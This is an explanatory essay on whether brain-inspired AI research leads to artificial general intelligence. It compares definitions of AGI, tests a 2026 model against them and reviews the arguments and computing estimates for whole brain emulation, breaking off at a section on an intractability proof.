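# Whether brain-inspired AI research leads to artificial general intelligence, and what surveys of researchers say

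## What brain-inspired AI and general AI mean

Brain-inspired AI research takes ideas, structures or algorithms from biological brains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine as capable as a person in every area. Researchers in computer science and neuroscience disagree about whether brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI. In a 2020 survey of 49 researchers in China, 74% answered that someday it will. The survey is part of *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University by Hannas, Chang and colleagues.

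Researchers define both "brain-inspired" and "general" in broader and narrower ways. The broadest definition of "brain-inspired" covers every AI system ever built, while no machine in 2026 comes close to meeting the strictest definition of "general". Two researchers who agree that brain-inspired research leads to general AI may therefore be predicting quite different things, and one who disagrees may only be using stricter definitions.

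### Levels of brain inspiration

Hannas and colleagues distinguish three levels of brain inspiration. At the most basic level, all AI is brain-inspired, because biological brains produce intelligence and any attempt to reproduce it on a computer imitates them. Neural nets, hidden layers (rows of units between a network's input and output) and connection weights (the adjustable strengths of the links between units) all have counterparts in nervous tissue. Large language models, the networks that learn from very large amounts of text and underlie today's leading AI systems, belong at this level.

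In weak brain-inspired AI, researchers pick something that brains do well, such as intuitive reasoning, recalling one thing by its association with another, or telling an object apart from its background, and build a system that does it too. The inspiration is metaphorical, so a program that finds a cat in a photograph succeeds at this level even if its algorithm has nothing in common with the visual cortex. A large language model could arguably count as weak brain-inspired AI too, because people often compare its results with human reasoning. The border between the basic and weak levels is therefore blurry.

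In strong brain-inspired AI, researchers try to write accurate mathematical descriptions of the brain processes behind a behavior, then run those descriptions on a computer to reproduce it. The model must correspond to what the neurons compute as well as produce the right output. Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine, whom Hannas and colleagues quote, describes such a program, in which researchers learn the algorithms of circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and build the next generation of artificial networks from them. Such work often involves spiking neural networks, which are artificial networks whose units communicate by timed pulses, as most neurons do, and neuromorphic hardware, which consists of chips whose circuits imitate features of nervous tissue.

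Ordinary artificial neural networks differ from the brain in many ways. A unit in such a network takes almost all of its input from the layer before it. A researcher quoted by the CSET team says a neuron in the brain gets 5% to 10% of its input from the preceding layer, and the rest from its neighbors and from neurons further downstream. Ordinary networks also lack system-wide oscillations and the chemicals that act outside the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Hannas and colleagues expected researchers to reproduce these features slowly and piecemeal.

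The CSET report gives three shortcomings of ordinary AI as reasons to pursue brain-inspired AI: it is narrow, it trains slowly and needs many examples, and its hardware and power are expensive. By comparison, the brain weighs about three pounds and runs on 25 watts. In 2020, narrowness meant proficiency at only one task, which no longer describes any leading model.

Whole brain emulation, which lies beyond all three levels, is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Researchers in strong brain-inspired AI look for principles and can discard whatever does not serve them, whereas an emulation has to keep everything that makes a difference in the brain it copies. For example, one species of roundworm has exactly 302 neurons. In an emulation of one such worm, each simulated neuron would act on the next as the living one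 does, so the simulated worm would recoil from a touch for the same internal reasons as the real one. A connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, is not enough for an emulation, because wiring constrains what a network can do but does not fully determine what it will do. A team might complete an emulation without understanding why the brain it copied works.

"Strong AI" is an old name for general AI, and Hannas and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with strong brain-inspired AI. A system can be either one without being the other. A spiking chip that only recognizes spoken digits is strongly brain-inspired but very narrow, while a general machine might use nothing from neuroscience beyond the basic idea of a neural network.

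### The gap between narrow and general AI

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a survey that Yi Zeng and Sun ran in China in 2021, defines narrow AI as a system that completes specific tasks and cannot extend its ability to other kinds of task by itself. Zeng works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Narrow systems can still outperform people, as AlphaGo does at the board game Go and AlphaFold does at predicting the shapes of proteins, but neither can do any part of the other's task.

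In their Levels of AGI framework, first presented in 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat how well a system performs and how widely it performs as two separate dimensions. Today's large models are hard to place on them. They handle thousands of kinds of task, so they aren't narrow in the old sense, but they fail at things that look easier than what they succeed at. Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

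*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Almost nobody noticed, and in 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same term for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, by around 2000 people were using "artificial intelligence" for narrow systems such as chess programs and spam filters, and the book's contributors wanted a name for the field's original ambition.

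Gubrud's definition compared a machine with the brain as well as with human work. The book's definition left out the brain and described a system that can solve a variety of problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that nobody knew about when it was built. Later definitions mostly follow the book's.

### What each definition requires

CSET defines general AI as "human-equivalent artificial intelligence", which is the shortest and least specific of the definitions. It leaves open which abilities must be equivalent and which human is the standard.

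Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom needed a more definite term for their expert survey, published in 2016, so they asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as AI that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". The definition counts whole professions, including everything that holding a job involves, and nursing and roofing count as much as accountancy. OpenAI's charter has a similar threshold, "most economically valuable work", but neither definition specifies which work to count. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys have also used the term HLMI for machines that outperform humans at every task, a much higher bar.

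Zeng and Sun say that AGI must be able to complete every task humans can and reach human level in every aspect of intelligence. It must also be autonomous, meaning that it adapts to challenges from its surroundings. They treat autonomy as something animals have in different degrees. In their survey, they asked which animal an autonomous AI might match by 2030, with answers ranging from the roundworm and the fruit fly to the human being. A program could be good at proving theorems and still rank low on this scale because the scale measures autonomy.

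Morris and colleagues define five levels of performance instead of a single threshold, with the top level above individual experts. The most relevant level here is "Competent AGI", which Genewein and colleagues use as their definition of AGI and describe as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't require manual work or the ability to hold down a job, so it is much easier to satisfy than Müller and Bostrom's.

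François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns to do something new rather than by what it can already do. Suppose two programs play a game equally well, one after ten minutes of practice and the other after ten million rounds. They are equally skilled at the game, but for Chollet only the quick learner shows much intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, applies this idea by placing a system in small interactive games without stating the rules or goal, which the system has to work out by trying things.

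However, efficiency has to be measured in some unit. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, compares a model with people by the number of actions each takes. It also gives two figures for what a human attempt at one game costs. The first is about $12.78, most of which pays for the participant's time. The second is 0.067 cents, which covers only the brain's energy, priced as electricity. Low energy use is one of the main reasons to model AI on the brain, and comparing energy instead of actions could give a very different result.

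*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with tests adapted from those used with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The tests cover ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. The score does not include motor skills or economic usefulness.

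Their scores for GPT-4 (27%) and GPT-5 (57%) are history by now, but they illustrate a difficulty with averaging. Write *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ for the ten scores, each between 0 and 1. The total is the plain mean, (*s*₁ + … + *s*₁₀)/10. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero in long-term memory storage, the capacity to take in new information and keep it. A model with nine perfect scores and the same zero would reach 90%, which sounds like near-completion for a mind that cannot learn anything lasting. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) answers this by recalculating the score with a range of exponents *p*. The usual formula for such a family of averages is

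((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*)/10)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average of the ten scores. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest abilities. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, which is 0 if any score is 0. GPT-5 scores 0 on at least one ability, so its overall score would be 0 instead of 57%.

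The objection applies more to the percentages than to the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at 100%, so a system that lacks memory can't meet it, however strong it is in mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, likewise explains that the systems of 2025 fail this test because it requires parity across the full profile. The averaging does, however, distort the impression of how much remains to be done.

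Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a framework in 2026 that scores ten faculties separately, without averaging them: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, and two composites, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would give the system private tasks that it cannot have seen in training, and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, so a weak faculty would stay visible however strong the others were. A system above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample in every faculty. The framework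 is still a plan. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

The taxonomy also explicitly classifies systems by what they accomplish, regardless of how they do it. This principle is implicit in most of the other definitions. None of the definitions in use today gives credit for resembling a brain, so the resemblance would matter only if it helped produce the required abilities.

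### Claude Fable 5.2 against the definitions

Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a fair test case. It and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) describes a deliberately varied set of tasks that Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave the model during early access. From one prompt, it turned a small light-up keyboard into a game console. There seemed to be no public instructions for this, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the device, worked out how to drive the lights and joystick, and wrote six games. Asked for a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter to alert equipment sellers to upcoming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would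 have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. The model also reconstructed a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on each of the 35 major works. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that it has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

The gaps are harder to describe than they were when models made plain mistakes. The first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and the next went too far the other way and became a children's game about ringing bells. The model confidently explained the rhythm of poems without using what Auden had written about them. It detected none of these faults by itself, though each took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out. Mollick stopped the business before it could take anyone's money, and doubts that the model could have run it alone. Huxiu's account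 of an AI-managed shop in San Francisco gives that doubt some support. The shop fell behind on rent, approved leave without scrutiny and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders applied the standards that Epoch expects of people. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). After newer models came out, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that still none of the six models then under test met the employee standard. These results are limited evidence because they come from a single, rather demanding employer, and a typical member of the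 public would probably fail there too.

Results on learning new skills are almost the reverse. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that people scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, while the leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5's early score as 0.43%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

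Those figures depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can carry over from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a Standard harness, in which the model carries over only the notes it saved, and a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning state so it can continue its earlier reasoning. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also attributes GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score to an adapter. Some of what looks like quick learning is therefore memory that the harness supplies. Whether that should count is partly a matter of taste. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, though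 they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

The table sets the model against the definitions.

| What AGI must do | Claude Fable 5.2 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Be "human-equivalent" | No verdict possible | The definition comes without a test |
| Carry out most professions as well as a typical human | Fails | Many professions need a body; even at desk work it needs supervision |
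| Complete all human tasks and adapt to its surroundings | Fails | The physical world alone rules it out, despite good results in unfamiliar games |
| Reach the median human level on most cognitive tasks | Nearly meets, arguably meets | Above the median in many fields, with gaps in judgment and sustained independent work |
| Learn new skills efficiently | Meets the current test | 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3, a test on which the harness can matter a great deal |
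| Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Doubtful | One missing ability is enough to fail, and long-term memory storage is the likely one |
| Outperform the human median on ten faculties | No verdict yet | Several faculties still lack good tests |

The entry for memory rests on indirect evidence, because no scores on that battery have been published for models after GPT-5. Huxiu describes GPT-6 Astra inventing compact notations to get through an unfamiliar game and then discarding them. Nothing accumulates from one task to the next, whereas a person who devised a useful shorthand would still remember it a week later.

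Whether current AI counts as AGI is hardest to decide when the standard is the median human. Mollick, whose own standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, calls it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". A more generous judgment is possible. The median adult cannot reprogram a keyboard, let alone solve a problem in theoretical physics, so a model might already do better on a simple count of cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues do not call it AGI because they also require breadth. The disagreement is over whether doing better at "most" tasks is a matter of counting them or also requires having no serious gaps.

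Reliability matters for the definitions that mention professions, because few employers would accept success only half the time. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of 70 minutes with an 80% success rate.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era", after calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. The column in Huxiu attributes the dispute over AGI to four incompatible definitions, based on economic value, learning efficiency, cognitive profile and the acceleration of research. People who apply different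 definitions will keep disagreeing about any machine, so their disagreement does not prove, as the column claims it does, that no machine has reached AGI.

### Four readings of "leads to AGI"

Even when both terms are defined, the claim that brain-inspired AI leads to AGI can be read in at least four ways. It can mean that brain-inspired AI could produce AGI in principle, that it will contribute to AGI, that it will be enough to produce AGI, or that it will produce it before other approaches do.

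The most modest claim is that, in principle, a system that copied enough of what a brain does would be generally intelligent. This can be true regardless of when such a system could be built, what it would cost, or whether anyone ever builds one. A philosopher can accept it based on an argument about copying brain function. Language models' benchmark scores are not evidence for or against it.

The claim that brain-inspired research will contribute to AGI means that the first AGI will use some ideas from neuroscience. At the basic level of brain inspiration, this is close to certain because the leading systems are already neural networks. The claim is only interesting at the strong level, where it means that findings about what neurons compute will give engineers something they would otherwise have lacked. Such findings might help with memory, a weakness in today's models. Hannas and colleagues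 list two goals of AI-brain research that match this weakness, continual learning (learning new tasks without losing old ones) and episodic memory (recalling particular past events). Engineers could also fill the gap with better software and no help from neuroscience. The natural way to check such claims is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes.

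Sufficiency is the much stronger claim that brain-inspired research, carried through, would produce AGI without a decisive ingredient from elsewhere. The obvious rival ingredient is scaling, which means improving a model by adding computing power, data and parameters (its adjustable numbers) without changing the basic design. If a brain-like memory module turned a very large language model into an AGI, brain-inspired research would have contributed, perhaps decisively, but nobody would have learned whether it could have produced AGI alone. Even strong experimental evidence that a single component helps is therefore weak evidence for sufficiency.

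The claim that brain-inspired AI will reach AGI first could be false even if all the other claims are true. Copying the brain might be a sound route to AGI that takes until 2100, while large language models get there decades earlier. Hannas and colleagues mention a view, held by some researchers, that would rule this out: brain-inspired AI, in the strong sense, is a precondition for AGI, so no other route can get there first.

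Whether AGI has already been reached depends on how it is defined. Anyone who takes Brockman's welcome at face value, or who thinks that Fable 5.2 already performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, must conclude that large language models reached AGI before strong brain-inspired AI did. Zeng and Sun require AGI to do everything that people do and to cope with a changing environment, so by their definition neither approach has reached it yet.

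## The theoretical argument that copying brain function would produce general intelligence

The most modest of the four readings, that brain-inspired AI could lead to AGI in principle, rests mainly on one argument. Brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence, so a computer that reproduced everything relevant about a brain would be generally intelligent too.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of machines that surpass human intelligence, presents the argument in three steps. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts obey laws. People will have the capacity to emulate that machine. If they do, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, had already listed the technical assumptions behind such a copy, after a 2007 workshop in Oxford with experts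 in neuroscience, computing and brain scanning. Put together, and without any date, the argument has four premises:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. They do so by physical processes.
3. A computer can reproduce the processes that matter for behavior.
4. A system that reproduces those processes behaves as intelligently as the brain it copies.

It follows that a computer can be generally intelligent. In his own version of the argument, Chalmers also concludes that human-level AI will arrive within centuries unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it. In 2010 he put the probability that it would arrive before 2100 at over one half. The argument without a timeline is easier to defend, but it gives no reason to expect human-level AI soon.

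### What each premise assumes

The premise that brains produce general intelligence is close to true by definition, because human ability is the standard for AGI. But it assumes that the brain produces intelligence more or less alone. If the body and its surroundings also contribute, a computer would have to simulate them too, which would add little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10¹⁴ operations per second for a complete body and several times that for a convincing environment, far less than they expect the brain itself to need.

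A copy of a single brain would also be only as general as a single person. A faithful copy of an accountant's brain would probably meet a definition of general intelligence based on the median human. It would fail Zeng and Sun's stricter definition, because no individual can do everything that humans can. The copy could become a surgeon, but only after training.

The premise that the processes are physical rules out a soul, or any other nonphysical cause that affects what neurons do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for one this strong, though he does not consider the question entirely settled. If such a cause existed, a perfect copy of the physical brain might behave strangely or do nothing. Engineers might still find a way to create the nonphysical part, but nobody could infer from the physics of the brain that they would.

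Most of the difficulty lies in the premise that a computer can reproduce the relevant processes. Sandberg and Bostrom divide this premise into narrower assumptions. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable part must not affect behavior. There must be a level of detail below which finer structure doesn't matter. Scientists must understand the components at that level well enough to model them, and it must be possible to build a computer that runs the model. If brain activity were uncomputable in a way that affected behavior, no ordinary computer could emulate a brain. If it were computable but required a computer the size of a planet, the argument would still be sound but would have no practical use.

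Reproducing a brain can mean either simulating it or emulating it. Let *x*(*t*) be the brain's state at time *t* and *I* its input. The state changes by some rule *f*, so *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and determines behavior by another rule, *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A simulation has to produce the same outputs, within a tolerance, but may use any rule to do so. An emulation has to use *f* itself, though it may label the states differently. A chatbot that imitated someone perfectly would be a simulation of that person but not necessarily an emulation, because it could generate its answers by a completely different rule.

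This standard can't be met if it is taken strictly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom respond that brains work despite being noisy. A copy whose errors were smaller than the brain's own noise might behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original could equally well have behaved, so it would be no less intelligent.

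The premise that the copy would behave as intelligently as the original then follows almost automatically, provided that "intelligent" describes behavior. AGI doesn't require a copy of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a scale of success that runs from a list of the brain's parts to an emulation that continues a particular person's identity. A "species generic" emulation, partway up the scale, would be enough for AGI because it shows the full range of human behavior and learning, though it has no individual's memories.

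### How much detail a copy needs

How detailed the copy has to be depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that large-scale events do not depend on the details of much smaller ones. Computers have it, so a program can emulate an old games console by reproducing its bits and instructions without simulating the electrons in its circuits. Physicists can likewise predict how a laser beam grows and decays without following each atom. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so predicting its large-scale motion requires simulating the small-scale motion as well. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain resembled a turbulent fluid at every scale.

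They distinguish 11 levels of detail, adapting a scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at the workshop. They don't estimate the processing required for the two coarsest levels, which model the brain as functional modules or as connected regions. The finest level includes quantum interactions, where physics may limit what a scan can capture. The table gives their estimates for the levels in between. Each level from the spiking network downward includes what the level above it tracks.

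| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual pulses and the changing state of synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
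| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of proteins that have joined together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, a range that spans a ten-million-fold difference in computing power. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. The poll is weak evidence, since people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are likely to think it feasible.

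Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. Researchers could test this by running an extremely detailed model of a brain and removing one kind of detail at a time until the behavior changed, but no such model exists. The indirect evidence is mixed. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions, so very small events sometimes have large effects. But brains function despite constant noise, which suggests that a lot of fine detail cancels out.

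Coarse and fine models are also difficult for opposite reasons. A coarse model runs on modest hardware, but its designers need to know what each part of the brain computes. A molecular model requires much less insight into the brain because molecules obey well-understood physics, but it needs vastly more computing power because designers who don't know which details to leave out have to simulate all of them.

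### The computing estimate

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks, given the right software. The report, for the grant-making organization then named Open Philanthropy, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its main method starts from the number of times per second that a pulse, or spike, arrives at a synapse:

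- 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ to 10⁴ synapses per neuron = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses
- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second
- 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second × 1 operation each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy, which limits the average rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assumed rates of around 10 or 100 spikes per second and were correspondingly higher.

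The figure of one operation per spike comes from a simple model of the synapse, in which each arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the synapse's weight. Adding the weight to the voltage is a single operation. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, because several studies suggest that a synapse stores only a few bits.

Real synapses are more complicated, because the effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds. One researcher, Sarpeshkar, allows at least 40 operations per spike for this instead of one, and using 40 raises the upper figure to 4 × 10¹⁶. The model must also calculate when each neuron fires and change the synapses as the brain learns. Allowing for all of this, Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the probability that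 the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

These figures are much lower than the 10¹⁸ that Sandberg and Bostrom give for a spiking network, and Carlsmith points out that their inputs actually multiply to 10¹⁹. Sandberg and Bostrom update each of 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times a second, at 10 operations per update, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith's simple model counts only the spikes that arrive. Two models of the same network can therefore differ 10,000-fold in the computation they require because of a programming choice, even with the same biological assumptions.

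Other methods give a rough check. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith regards all these numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the published estimates come from multiplying the same few quantities and would all be wrong if that approach were wrong.

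In 2020 a V100, an AI chip that cost about $10,000, could perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second. By Nvidia's specifications, its later B200 chip performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. One B200 exceeds the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and about two dozen would reach the top of the plausible range. If the copy had to include each cell's electrophysiology, it would need 10²² operations per second, or more than two million B200s.

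Simulating a brain takes memory as well as arithmetic. A B200 has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory, while Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes, so storing it would take over 40,000 chips. Eugene Izhikevich could not store all the connections in a large brain simulation, so he had the program regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### The missing knowledge

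Computing power on the scale of Carlsmith's estimate has existed since at least 2020, when the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Nobody has emulated a human brain on it, because researchers don't know what program to run.

An emulation needs a scan of the brain, a way to turn the scan into a model, and a computer to run the model. For levels 4 to 6, the workshop participants thought the scan would have to resolve blocks of tissue measuring 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers. Storing a complete map at a similar resolution would take about a billion terabytes. The scan would show the structure of dead, sliced tissue, and researchers would have to infer from it how each cell had behaved when alive.

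Neuroscientists currently lack the measurements to copy brain function reliably. Carlsmith reports that they cannot record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they do not know how a neuron responds to most of the inputs it might receive. A neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 types of ion channel, the pores that control its electrical behavior. The tools for measuring such properties have improved very little in 20 years, and results from cells in a dish may not hold in a living brain. For most circuits away from the senses and muscles, nobody knows what task the circuit performs, which makes it hard to judge whether a model of it is adequate. Even the roundworm, whose wiring researchers mapped by 1986, has proved hard to simulate faithfully.

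More data might not be enough to explain how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the processor's behaviors. Hobbyists and engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which provided the equivalent of a perfect connectome. Jonas and Kording could also observe every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with neurons.

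One of their experiments copied the lesion study, in which neuroscientists look at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. The researchers disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not for others. These transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that happen to matter more to one game than another, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip contains "a Donkey Kong transistor". An analysis of the wiring diagram sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real patterns in the data without revealing how the processor works.

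The study is fairly encouraging for whole brain emulation. Researchers could use the chip's wiring map to simulate the processor perfectly and run the games, even though the neuroscience methods could not explain how it worked. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise think that an emulation needs detailed knowledge of the parts but little understanding of the whole. However, the comparison makes brain emulation look easier than it is. The engineers knew exactly what a transistor does with its inputs, while neurons are far more complicated, partly random, and come in hundreds of kinds.

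The study is much less encouraging for strong brain-inspired AI, which depends on the kind of explanation that the methods failed to provide for a 1970s chip.

### Objections about minds and computation

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that human minds surpass any machine. He relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas thought a person could still see that the statement is true. A common reply is that the person could be sure of this only if they knew the rules were consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules their own brain follows.

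The physicist Roger Penrose also holds that no computation can match human thinking, and attributes the difference to quantum processes in the brain that follow no algorithm. Chalmers replies that these processes would still be physical, so engineers could build an artificial system that uses them. If both are right, artificial general intelligence is possible, but a computer program would not be enough, and anyone who wanted to copy a brain would first have to invent a new kind of hardware. Hubert Dreyfus's objection that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules is easier to answer, because artificial neural networks don't work that way either.

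*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attacks the same premise more broadly. It rejects the inference from "the brain is physical" to "a computer can do what it does", on the ground that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that produces general intelligence. The criticism is fair, because the inference also requires computability and scale separation, and nobody has demonstrated either for the brain. The essay's conclusion that AGI is impossible is much harder to support. An emulation needs only rules for how the brain's parts affect one another, not equations that describe the whole brain. It also doesn't have to predict what a particular brain will do next, just as weather models can produce realistic storms without being able to forecast the weather on a given day next year.

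John Searle and Ned Block accept, for the sake of argument, that a computer could emulate a brain, but deny that the emulation would therefore have a mind. In Searle's best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. The person gives good answers without understanding them. Chalmers thinks a system that duplicated the brain's internal computations would also have a mind. But his argument for AI doesn't depend on this, because he measures intelligence only by behavior, and a machine that produced all the right answers without understanding them would still transform the world.

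The same reply applies to the view that consciousness needs living tissue because it depends on something that cells do and computers do not, such as keeping themselves alive. On this view, a simulated brain would no more be conscious than a simulated stomach could digest food. That may be true, but current definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. An unconscious emulation that could learn any job a person can learn would satisfy them. Whether it was conscious would still matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it, and for anyone who hoped to survive as an emulation.

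A behavioral definition of intelligence does not answer the objection that consciousness may contribute to intelligent behavior in a way that no computer can reproduce. If it does, an emulation would lack experience and also make mistakes that the original would not. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this, even if consciousness helps cause behavior. Unlike the dispute over whether an emulation has experiences, this objection could be tested, but only with a finished emulation.

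### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human cognition is a form of computation but say they have proved that building a human-like mind is intractable. In computer science, a problem is intractable if every method of solving it needs resources that grow explosively with the size of the problem, so solving it can be possible in principle and still take longer than the age of the universe.

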